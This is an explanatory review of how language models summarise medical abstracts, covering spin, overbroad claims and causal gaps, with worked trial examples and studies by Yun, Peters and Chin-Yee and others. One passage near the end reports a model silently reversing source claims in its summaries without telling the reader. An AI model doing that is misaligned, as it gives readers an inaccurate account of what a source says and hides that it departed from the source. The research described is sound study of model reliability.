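# Unsupported claims and causal gaps in LLM-written scientific abstracts

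## What can go wrong between a study's findings and its abstract?

An abstract is the summary, usually a few hundred words long, at the start of a scientific paper. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft abstracts, shorten them and rewrite them in plain language for patients. A model can repeat a claim that the study didn't support, add an unsupported claim of its own, or recommend an action without showing how the findings lead to it. Much of the research on these errors concerns medicine, where one wrong sentence can change how a doctor treats a patient.

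### Who reads only the abstract

Readers use an abstract mainly to decide whether to read the rest of the paper. In *PRISMA for Abstracts*, Beller, Glasziou and colleagues (2013) drew up a checklist for abstracts of systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on one question. They point out that many people can read only the abstract because a paywall or slow connection blocks the full text, or because the paper exists only in a language they cannot read. According to *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, health workers in some regions may have easy access only to abstracts and may base care decisions on them alone.

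Readers with full access often stop at the abstract too. Beller and colleagues report that users of PubMed, the main free index of medical papers, open abstracts about 2.5 times as often as full texts. That figure covers all users, including students and scientists. *Analysis of queries sent to PubMed at the point of care* tracked searches by 94 hospital specialists and residents at work from October 2005 to January 2007. Of their 3,205 queries, 31% led them to open an abstract and 14% a full text. These data are old, and clicks are a poor measure of reading, but in both sets of logs users opened abstracts more often than full texts.

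Most medical abstracts follow a fixed order of purpose, methods, results and conclusions. The results sentences report what the researchers measured, such as the number of patients, the size of a difference and the uncertainty around it. Readers can check these against the paper's tables. The conclusion sentence gives what the checklist of Beller and colleagues calls a "general interpretation of the results and important implications". The writer has to infer this interpretation because it isn't in the tables, and can infer more than the results support.

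### A breast cancer trial

*Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole* (Osborne, Pippen and colleagues, 2002) studied 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. Researchers randomly assigned each woman to a monthly injection of fulvestrant or a daily anastrozole tablet. The primary outcome, the measurement that researchers choose in advance as the main test of a treatment, was the time until the disease progressed.

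*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which investigates how language models handle overstated trial results, reprints an abstract by Osborne and colleagues with fulvestrant masked as treatment A and anastrozole as comparator B. Osborne and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 0.92 for time to progression (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, P = .43) and conclude that fulvestrant is "at least as effective" as anastrozole.

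The hazard here is the rate at which patients whose cancer has not yet progressed either progress or die at any given moment. The hazard ratio is the hazard on treatment A divided by the hazard on comparator B. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.92 means that the rate of progression or death was 8% lower on treatment A.

With 400 patients, though, chance differences between the groups can change that number a good deal. Statisticians build a 95% confidence interval by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials, and in practice people read it as the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. This one runs from a rate 26% lower on treatment A to a rate 14% higher. The P value means that if the two drugs were identical on this outcome, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big in about 43 of every 100 such trials. By convention, researchers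 call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5 in 100.

So the trial showed neither a difference nor equality, because the interval is consistent with treatment A being clearly better, about the same, or somewhat worse. A small enough trial will fail to find a difference between almost any two treatments. To establish "at least as effective", researchers have to state a non-inferiority margin, which the abstract doesn't mention. The margin is how much worse the new drug could be and still count as good enough, and researchers have to show that the whole interval stays on the right side of it.

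The European Medicines Agency's *Scientific Discussion* (2005), which assessed fulvestrant for the European market, explains why. The manufacturer had designed the trial to show that fulvestrant was superior, with enough patients to detect a hazard ratio of 0.70 or lower, or 1.43 or higher. The company turned to non-inferiority only after the trial failed to show superiority. It convened independent experts who had not seen the results, and they reasoned that patients on anastrozole go about 5 months before progression and untreated patients perhaps 3. They thought a new drug should keep at least half of that 2-month benefit, which means 4 months before progression, and 5 divided by 4 gives a margin of 1.25.

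The trial's upper limit of 1.14 falls below that margin. The EMA accepted non-inferiority after combining the trial with a second one of similar design, which gave a joint hazard ratio of 0.95 and an interval of 0.82 to 1.10. According to the pooled analysis in *First-line endocrine therapy for postmenopausal patients*, two later trials favoured fulvestrant at twice the dose in women receiving their first hormone treatment for metastatic disease. So "at least as effective" may well have been true, if it means "not much worse". But readers could not have learned that from the 2002 abstract, so the claim was unsupported when it was published, even if it later turned out to be right.

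### Faithfulness and support

When a language model summarises an abstract like this one, its output can be unfaithful or unsupported. The output is faithful if it agrees with the source text the model was given, such as a paper, an abstract or a list of results. A claim is supported if the study's design and results justify it, whoever makes it. A reader can check faithfulness by comparing the two texts, but checking support requires going back to the methods and numbers, and sometimes noticing that something is missing, as with the margin.

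Combining the two gives four possible outcomes for any claim in a generated text. The sentences below are illustrations, not model outputs, and show where different summaries of the breast cancer abstract would fall.

| | The claim agrees with the source text | The claim departs from the source text |
|---|---|---|
| **The study supports it** | *Supported claim kept:* "Tumours responded in 17.5% of patients on each treatment." | *Source error corrected:* "The trial did not show that the treatments differ in time to progression, and it does not prove them equal." |
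| **The study does not support it** | *Inherited error:* "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B." | *Introduced error:* "Treatment A delays progression for longer than comparator B." |

A check that only compares the abstract with the paper will pass an error copied from the paper and penalise an abstract that corrects it. It does catch errors the model introduces, which are what most people mean when they worry about a model making things up.

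Real abstracts are a little messier than the table. A source can be inconsistent. The interval in Osborne and colleagues' results undercuts their conclusion, so a summary can match one and contradict the other. That is a reason to sort individual claims rather than whole summaries. Correcting a source is also harder than it looks. Researchers who rewrote this abstract for an earlier experiment changed the conclusion to say that treatment A "was not more effective than comparator B". This is much closer to the evidence, but read literally it still goes too far, because the interval also includes a 26% lower rate of progression. "Did not prove more effective" would be safe.

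The table also doesn't cover omissions, which can leave a lopsided impression even when every claim in a summary is supported. The original abstract omits two results that the rewritten version includes. Time to treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups, and 35.4% of patients on treatment A had died, compared with 33.5% on comparator B.

A faithful summary can therefore mislead. As The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reported, Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer trial abstract with or without overstated results. In every trial, the primary outcome was non-significant. Those who read the overstated version rated the treatment as more beneficial, by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10, according to Yun and colleagues. The clinicians run, publish and review trials, so inexperience does not explain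 the difference. A model that copied the overstated abstract word for word would be faithful to it and would give readers the same impression.

People also repeat such claims without software. Vergote and Robertson (2004), in *Fulvestrant is an effective and well-tolerated endocrine therapy for postmenopausal women*, reviewed both anastrozole trials and repeated "at least as effective", which the combined data supported by then. But their closing sentence changes this to "equal efficacy", which an interval from 0.82 to 1.10 cannot establish.

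### The main kinds of unsupported claim

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify, for instance by stressing a favourable secondary outcome when the primary one showed no benefit. The term does not imply an intent to deceive.

A claim can also be too broad, covering patients, doses or settings that the researchers did not study. For example, "Fulvestrant works as well as other hormone treatments" would be too broad because, when the manufacturer tested the same dose against tamoxifen as a first treatment, EMA could not conclude that fulvestrant was superior or non-inferior.

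A third error is to claim a cause where the study found only an association. If people who take a supplement have fewer heart attacks, the supplement may be protecting them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. It is hard to tell which from a study that only observes them.

Finally, an abstract may recommend something without the steps that lead to it. A missing or unsupported causal step is called a causal gap. For example, "Doctors should prescribe fulvestrant to prolong life" assumes that slower progression means longer survival, but the breast cancer trial showed neither slower progression nor longer survival.

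Some researchers use "spin" for nearly all of these errors, including unjustified causal claims and extrapolation. The narrower sense is more useful for checking an abstract, because readers need to compare the abstract with a different part of the paper to find each error: the primary outcome for spin, the participants for excessive scope, and the study design for false causal claims.

### Spin before language models

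Human authors were overstating results in abstracts long before they could use language models. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and selected the 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome that was not statistically significant. Two readers assessed each report using a standard form. Within the abstracts, spin was more common in the conclusions than in the results sections, as one would expect, because conclusions interpret the results. It appeared in 42 conclusions (58.3%, the source of the often-quoted "about 60%") and 27 results sections (37.5%). It also appeared in 13 of the reports' titles.

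The 60% applies only to trials whose main result was not significant. These are the trials whose authors have the most reason to look for positive results elsewhere, so the figure is a poor guide to medical abstracts in general. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 72 reports, with a confidence interval of 46% to 70%.

Later studies of single specialties found spin at similar or higher rates. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found it in 44 of 78 conclusions from acupuncture trial abstracts. Six of the 78 made the same mistake as the breast cancer abstract, treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts. The teams did not all apply the same rules, so some of the difference between specialties may reflect how strictly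 they judged the abstracts. Still, when a model is asked to summarise a trial that missed its primary outcome, there is a good chance that the source text already overstates the result.

### Five writing tasks

The possible errors depend on what the model receives and what it has to produce. Researchers have tested five tasks, and an error rate measured on one may not hold for another.

- **Summarising a published abstract or paper.** The source text already contains the authors' conclusion, so the model can inherit an error or introduce one.
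- **Simplifying an abstract for lay readers.** The same errors are possible, with an added risk: plain wording tends to drop the technical qualifiers that kept a claim narrow. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models this task, asking for summaries that a fifth-grader could follow.
- **Writing a conclusion from results.** The model sees the findings without the authors' interpretation. It has no conclusion to copy, so an overstated one is usually its own work.
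- **Revising an author's paragraph.** The author has already chosen how firmly to state each claim, and a model asked only to improve the prose may change that along with the style.
- **Writing a whole paper.** The model produces the results section as well as the abstract. An abstract can then agree perfectly with the paper beneath it while both misreport what happened in the experiment.

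## When a source overstates its results, does the model repeat the overstatement?

The evidence so far suggests that models usually repeat the overstatement. Most of that evidence comes from one experiment on models from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment measured repetition indirectly, by how favourable the models' summaries looked.

Yun and colleagues used 30 cancer trial abstracts that contain spin, including the one for the breast cancer trial. Each came with a second version from which researchers had removed the spin for the earlier experiment with 300 clinicians. The masked drug names make it harder for a model to rely on information about the drugs from its training.

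Of the 22 models, seven were commercial (including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash), eight were general models with downloadable weights, and seven had extra training on medical text. Each model had to classify an abstract as containing spin or not, rate the treatment based on the abstract, and rewrite the abstract so that a child could follow it.

### Spotting spin and being swayed by it

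For the detection task, the prompt explained what spin is and asked whether each abstract contained it, yes or no. The models' average accuracy was 0.67. Guessing would score 0.50, and a few models got that score by giving the same answer every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an accuracy of 0.97, or about 58 of the 60 abstracts classified correctly. Extra medical training did not consistently improve accuracy.

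In the rating task, the models scored the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. The gap is a model's average score for the spun versions minus its average score for the edited ones. It averaged 3.38 points across the 22 models, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. Every model had a larger gap than the clinicians, ranging from 1.24 for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, both small medical models.

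Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a gap of 2.50, more than three times the clinicians', even though it could identify nearly every spun abstract when asked. The other models that were good at detecting spin had much the same problem. So a model can recognise spin and still be swayed by it when answering a different question. Clinicians were also swayed, though less strongly. According to The ASCO Post, they rated the spun trials as less rigorous than the edited ones (4.5 against 5.1) but still rated the treatments as more beneficial.

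The figure of 3.38 does not measure how far the models misjudged the treatments, because a spun abstract and its edited version can report different results. One pair describes a trial of an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. The spun version stresses the women with mildly abnormal smear results, in whom the addition found more precancerous changes (14.4% against 11.4%). The edited version gives the result for the two groups as a whole, 21.8% against 19.9%, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4o Mini scored the benefit at 7 for the spun version and 3 for the edited one. Part of that gap is a fair response to the text, since sensible readers who each saw only one version would also give different scores.

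That applies to the clinicians as well, so the comparison with them is still useful, though rough. The clinicians gave low scores throughout, averaging 3.6 for spun abstracts and 2.9 for edited ones. Models may use more of the scale, so a gap nearly five times as large doesn't mean that a model is five times as easily swayed by spin.

### From the abstract to the lay summary

A rating is not a summary, and a model swayed by spin might still write a neutral one. The third task was meant to find out. It had three steps:

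1. Each of the 22 models wrote a fifth-grade summary of both versions of every abstract, which makes 1,320 summaries.
2. Three LLM judges, which are language models that score text, read each summary without the abstract and rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model.
3. For each judge, Yun and colleagues subtracted the average score for summaries of edited abstracts from the average for summaries of spun ones.

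The gap in favourability between the two summaries in a pair was 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points, depending on the judge. It would have been close to zero if the writers had removed the spin.

Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B's summaries of both versions of a leukaemia trial abstract show how this happens. Its summary of the edited abstract ends by saying that treatment A wasn't better than the regular medicine. Its summary of the spun abstract says that treatment A improved blood counts and that girls did better than boys. It also says that survival was about the same in both groups, and then that using treatment A "itself was a good thing for survival".

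In a subtler case, Llama 3 8B summarised a trial that gave patients information before chemotherapy to reduce their distress. Both of its summaries report that the information did not reduce overall stress. The one based on the spun abstract leaves a more positive impression, because it gives more space to the specific worries that did ease and adds that some already distressed patients benefited.

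### How far to trust the judges

The judges are a weak point, because spin had swayed all three in the rating task. The choice of judging model also mattered more than the choice of writing model, so the size of any one gap is hard to interpret.

But the judges saw only the summaries and weren't told which kind of abstract each came from. A gullible judge can exaggerate a difference between two summaries, but it can't consistently favour one side unless the summaries of spun abstracts differ systematically from the others. The summaries were therefore carrying over something favourable from the spun abstracts, although some of it may have been the different numbers in the two versions.

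The judges' scores for the original abstracts offer another check:

| Judge | Gap on the original abstracts | Gap on the 22 models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

Simplifying the abstracts hardly changed the gaps. As far as these judges can tell, the average summary contained about as much spin as its source. Yun and colleagues consider it unclear whether models amplify spin. The averages can't resolve this, because some writers may have amplified it while others reduced it.

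The summaries were meant for lay readers, but no lay readers rated them. The nearest evidence comes from news stories. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 900 people, nearly all of them patients, to read a story about a drug either with its original spin or rewritten without it. Those who read the original rated the drug as more likely to benefit patients. The difference, out of 10, was 1.7 points for stories about animal and laboratory studies, 1.8 for early non-randomised trials and 2.3 for randomised trials.

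These readers were swayed much more than the clinicians were. But the stories were an extreme test, because the researchers deliberately picked ones with spin and added warnings to the rewritten versions, such as that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells reach patients. Still, a summary for a fifth-grader is closer to a news story than to an abstract, because it leaves out most of the numbers that would let a reader question the conclusion.

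People who pass on research results also repeat spin. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) followed 41 trials from the abstract to the press release to the news. Of the 17 abstracts with spin in their conclusions, 16 led to press releases and news stories with the same spin. Of the 24 abstracts without spin, only three led to press releases with spin, which the news stories then repeated. In this small sample, most of the spin in the news came from the abstracts.

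Yun and colleagues compared ratings and did not check whether each overstated claim survived in the summary. Their experiment shows that language models pass spin on, but it therefore gives no figure comparable to "16 out of 17" for how often readers should expect this.

### Asking the model to look for spin first

Since many models can detect spin when asked, an obvious remedy is to ask. Yun and colleagues tried three versions of this in the rating task, each with an instruction to be more sceptical of an abstract that contains spin:

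- When the prompt stated correctly whether the abstract contained spin, the average gap fell from 3.38 to 1.94.
- When the prompt used the model's own earlier answer from the detection task, which was often wrong, the gap fell only to 2.59.
- When a single prompt asked the model to decide whether there was spin and then to rate the benefit, the gap fell to 1.14.

Oddly, the last of these beat the correct label. Yun and colleagues connect this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Some models may also have started scoring all abstracts lower, whether or not they were spun. With the combined prompt, GPT-4o Mini lowered its score for the spun colposcopy abstract from 7 to 4 and for the edited one from 3 to 2.

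The benefit varied a lot between models. The gap between ratings of spun and edited abstracts fell from 2.50 to 0.10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 2.50 to 0.87 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 4.83 to 3.60 for Med42 70B, a medical model. AlpaCare 7B overcorrected and rated the spun abstracts lower than the edited ones.

All these numbers are for ratings. Yun and colleagues did not test whether asking models to look for spin first also reduces spin in the summaries they write. The remedy adds only one sentence to a prompt, so it is worth trying, but a user would have to check the result.

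### Weaker effects outside cancer research

Because thirty pairs from one specialty is a small sample, Yun and colleagues repeated the tasks with 150 abstracts that human reviewers had identified as containing spin. These came from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. This time GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, so the researchers call the data semi-synthetic.

Nearly every figure was lower than it had been with the cancer abstracts. Average detection accuracy was 0.60, and the best model, GPT-4o Mini, reached 0.77. The gap in benefit ratings was 1.99 points. For the plain-language summaries, the gap was 0.80 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, 1.69 with GPT-4o Mini and 1.70 with OpenBioLLM 70B. A correct label cut the rating gap to 1.05, but the model's own label left it almost unchanged at 2.00. Detecting spin first also helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts.

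The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o removed less of the spin than the human researchers did, which would make the two versions more alike and any gap between them smaller. The researchers also added results that authors had left out, such as the deaths in the breast cancer trial, which nobody can do from the abstract alone. Cancer abstracts may also contain more spin than abstracts in other specialties, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The effect went in the same direction in those specialties, but its size is uncertain.

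### What the model has to work from

*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* identified spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. In 20 of them, the spin included optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging". A model can remove a word like that without further information. Three of the trials selectively left out outcomes, and a model can't restore a result that isn't in its source text.

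The amount of the abstract that the model receives therefore matters. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models to classify 250 cancer trials by whether they had met their primary outcome. The models did not write summaries. The best model, o1, was right for 92% of the trials when it saw only the abstract's conclusion and for 97% when it saw the title and the whole abstract.

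In ten failed trials, o1 classified the trial as a success when given only the conclusion, but not when given the full abstract. Six of those conclusions omitted the primary outcome. One reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another mixed improved secondary outcomes with the unimproved primary one without saying which was which. The last two contained no spin. They named the better treatment, and o1 seems to have interpreted it as the new one.

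A fairly capable model usually reaches the right basic conclusion when given the results. But a direct question about the primary outcome, unlike a request for a summary, points the model to the relevant sentence.

An abstract may state results more firmly than the rest of the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave the full text of articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. After exclusions, 14,149 articles had scores.

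In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. A model that reads only abstracts will often start from stronger claims than one that also reads the discussion, and so may overstate the paper's results.

That last step is an inference, because Thelwall tested no summaries and the model saw all three sections at once. The scores come from one model and one publisher, MDPI, and no human checked them. Thelwall argues that a human check is unnecessary because the question is how language models interpret the text. That is reasonable, but we still don't know whether people would see the same difference. A firmer claim also isn't always unsupported. Authors tend to put their limitations in the discussion section, which could lower that section's score even when the abstract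 is accurate.

Adding the discussion to the source text may not help either. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* covers 147 small preliminary trials in hip and knee replacement, which are meant to find out whether a larger trial is practical. The reviewers found spin in 78.9% of the abstracts and 79.6% of the discussions, mostly because authors wrote about how well the treatment might work. Spin was less common in the separate conclusions, at 56.5%. Giving a model the methods and results is more useful than giving it more of the authors' interpretation.

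*Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a newsletter for hospital doctors that had 648 subscribers by March 2025. OpenAI models write its trial summaries from the abstracts, because most of the full papers are behind paywalls. A reviewer compared 96 summaries with their abstracts and found that 92.7% reported the primary outcome accurately and four included information that wasn't in the abstract.

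Those are respectable figures for faithfulness. A clinician also checks each summary before it goes out, but both checks compare the summary with the abstract, so neither would catch an error inherited from it. The newsletter has used GPT-4o Mini since February 2025, and that model had a 3.57-point gap in Yun and colleagues' rating task. How often the newsletter has repeated spin is unknown.

Training data may add to the problem. *Less is More (2026)* points out that data sets for scientific summarisation commonly treat a paper's own abstract as the ideal summary, although some of these abstracts draw conclusions stronger than the evidence. A model trained to imitate them could learn to overstate results.

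### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of spun and edited abstracts on 2026 models, but several recent studies address related questions. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) tested only part of spin detection, whether two descriptions of an outcome match, and used older models with at most 8 billion parameters.

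Other experiments suggest that models still rely heavily on the text they receive and how it is worded. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context (2026)* added misleading statements to medical questions, and average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Statements that sounded like formal rules were the most damaging. However, the statements were fabricated, which is cruder than spin, and the models were answering questions rather than writing abstracts.

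In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, differently worded questions about the same trial abstracts, such as whether a treatment works or whether it does *not* work. The answers to the positive and negative questions agreed about the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. The wording therefore had a small effect, and the models' inconsistency when asked the same question twice may be more worrying.

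The closest recent test of summarising is *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026). They wrote pairs of short documents that each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in their claim, with one making a claim the models accept as true and the other a conflicting claim. When simply asked for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported about 99% of the claims it accepted and 66.7% of those that conflicted with its beliefs. On topics where models have no confident belief, such as open scientific questions, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time.

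Spun claims probably belong mostly with the open questions. A model can use general knowledge to recognize that the claim that vaccines cause autism is false, but to judge whether treatment A is at least as effective as comparator B, it has to compare the conclusion with the hazard ratio a few lines earlier. This experiment did not test whether models make that comparison.

When the models did depart from a source, they didn't always tell the reader. On documents with unsafe or socially biased claims, one version of Tulu 3 70B, an open-weight model, reversed the claim without comment in 46.9% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.3% and more often refused to summarise. If a model silently corrected a spun abstract, its summary might be closer to the evidence, but a reader couldn't tell from the summary that the abstract's conclusion was different.

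## Do models broaden claims that the source kept narrow?

In a trial in young people with type 2 diabetes, the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, summarised the abstract by saying that "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" in this group. The summary leaves out the doses, the 26-week period, the comparison with placebo and the result for body mass index, and it adds the word "safe", which doesn't appear in the original conclusion.

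The source's conclusion was specific, so the model added this breadth itself. The example comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), a study of 4,900 summaries from ten models. By the paper's count, six of the ten models generalised significantly more often than the abstracts they summarised.

### Three kinds of broadening

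Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarise published texts, producing 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. They used 200 abstracts published up to December 2023, half from four general medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, and half from four multidisciplinary ones, including *Nature* and *Science*. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Claude 2. The researchers added six newer ones in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

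Two researchers then read the claims about results in every source text and summary, looking for three features:

- **A generic**, meaning an unquantified present-tense statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- **The present tense.** "The treatment was effective" describes one group of patients, while "the treatment is effective" extends the result to the here and now.
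- **Advice**, such as a statement that doctors should recommend a therapy, where the source only described how patients fared.

A text counted as generalised if it had at least one of these; otherwise it counted as restricted. A third researcher recoded 100 texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement was good, with a kappa of at least 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

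This procedure tests whether a summary is faithful to its source. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether a study's evidence justified the broader claim, or even the original one, so a summary that broadens a well-established finding counts the same as one that broadens a fluke. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from one model with one prompt, and it measures how often summaries made broader claims than their sources, not how often those claims were inaccurate.

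### What the models kept and what they added

The 100 medical abstracts are the best basis for comparison because all ten models summarised them. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion. When the prompt asked only for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one.

That net figure reflects changes in both directions. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted abstracts and narrowed 3 of the 20 generalised ones, so the 65 consists of 48 added generalisations and 17 kept ones. The same calculation gives the totals for the other newer models. The paper does not report the split between kept and added generalisations shown below, which is computed from the published counts.

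| Model | Generalisations kept, of 20 | Generalisations added, of 80 | Total, of 100 | Total with a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 71 | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 48 | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 29 | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 15 | 26 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 22 | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 14 | 31 | 24 |

With the simple prompt, every model kept between 15 and 18 of the 20 generalisations already in the source, but the number they added ranged from 14 to 71. The kept generalisations, shown in the first column, aren't necessarily errors. The choice of model seems to have had much more effect on how many generalisations a summary added than on how many it kept.

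The split also changes how to interpret the paper's headline finding that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Those percentages are net increases across all 100 abstracts, including 20 that already made broad claims and so could not add to the increase. Among the 80 restricted abstracts, the range is 36% to 91%.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude, whose summaries "did not significantly differ" from the abstracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added the fewest generalisations of the newer models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries included twice as many generalised texts as the abstracts did, almost the same ratio as ChatGPT-4.5's. Peters and Chin-Yee count ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models that overgeneralised (P = .047) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the four that did not (P = .064), but neither result meets the stricter threshold of .025 that they had set for this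 analysis. As with the breast cancer trial, a non-significant difference is not evidence that the summaries and abstracts generalise equally often.

### Why "nine times" means 65% against 20%

According to Peters and Chin-Yee, ChatGPT-4o's summaries were nine times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. The nine is an odds ratio, since nine times the abstracts' rate of 20% would be 180%.

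The odds of something are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. For the medical abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion are 20 to 80, or 0.25. For ChatGPT-4o's summaries, they are 65 to 35, or about 1.86. Dividing 1.86 by 0.25 gives a raw odds ratio of 7.4. The published ratio of 9 comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences between individual abstracts and between test conditions.

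65% is only 3.25 times 20%. Odds ratios always exaggerate the difference when people read them as ratios of percentages, and the exaggeration grows as the percentages rise. Llama 3.3 70B has a published odds ratio of 39, which corresponds to 89% against 20%. The differences are still large, but percentages describe them better.

### Mostly a change of tense

For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee also break down the changes by type across all 200 abstracts. The totals at first seem inconsistent with the counts by type. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo has a total of 41 overgeneralisations, but 51 of its summaries gained a generic claim, 41 moved from the past to the present tense, and 5 gained advice. The total equals the tense count in every combination of the four models and three prompts that the researchers tested.

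The definitions probably explain this. A generic is in the present tense by definition, and advice nearly always is, so in practice a text counts as "generalised" if it states a result in the present tense. An abstract that already does so can still gain a generic, which raises the generic count but not the total.

The headline figures therefore seem to record how often a model changed the past tense to the present. Sometimes that hardly matters. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated", and few readers would read the two sentences differently. The dulaglutide summary dropped the doses and the time limit and added a claim of safety, yet each of these two summaries counts as one overgeneralisation. Other published examples change more than the scope of a claim, by turning an association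 with diabetes risk into an effect or calling a vein procedure effective where the source had called it safe.

Advice was rare. Depending on the model and prompt, the older models added it to between 1 and 10 of the 200 abstracts and removed it from between 4 and 10.

The results also depend on the choice of journals. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 were already generalised, including only 20 of the 100 from medical journals, which leaves 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries included 33 more generalised texts than the originals, 30 of them in the medical half. Llama 2 70B's included 31 more in the medical half and 5 fewer in the other. Leading medical journals commonly report results in the past tense, and the models did not keep to that convention. The experiment provides much less evidence about fields where authors already write in the present tense,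 because only 12 of the multidisciplinary abstracts had room to become broader.

This gives some support to a criticism by Grawitch in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*. Grawitch argues that abstracts are the most constrained and defensible part of a paper, whereas readers expect some interpretation from a summary. If summaries are judged against abstracts, any attempt to say what the findings mean will look like a mistake. On this view, the study detects departures from cautious wording very well but has no principled way to tell an exaggeration from a reasonable inference.

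The last point is right, and more coding of tense won't show whether the broader claims are justified. Someone would have to go back to each trial and decide whether its design supports the broader claim. But the argument about genre is too strong. A user who asks for a summary of one text has not asked the model to extend it, and a doctor who reads that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" has no way of knowing that the summary omitted the 26-week timeframe. Abstracts are also not always the cautious part of a paper. In most of the journals that Thelwall examined, they were firmer than the discussions. This weakens Grawitch's premise but doesn't refute it, because a claim can be firm without being broad.

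### Compared with expert summaries

Human authors also broaden claims, so Peters and Chin-Yee looked for summaries written by people as well. They found 100 clinical articles covered by *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short expert summaries of new medical research. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles from the full text.

The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The widely repeated "nearly five times" comes from this odds ratio.

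The pooled figure combines widely different results. Converted from the published coefficients, the odds ratio against the experts was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo, which lowered the average. A reader in March 2025 was more likely to be using ChatGPT-4o or DeepSeek.

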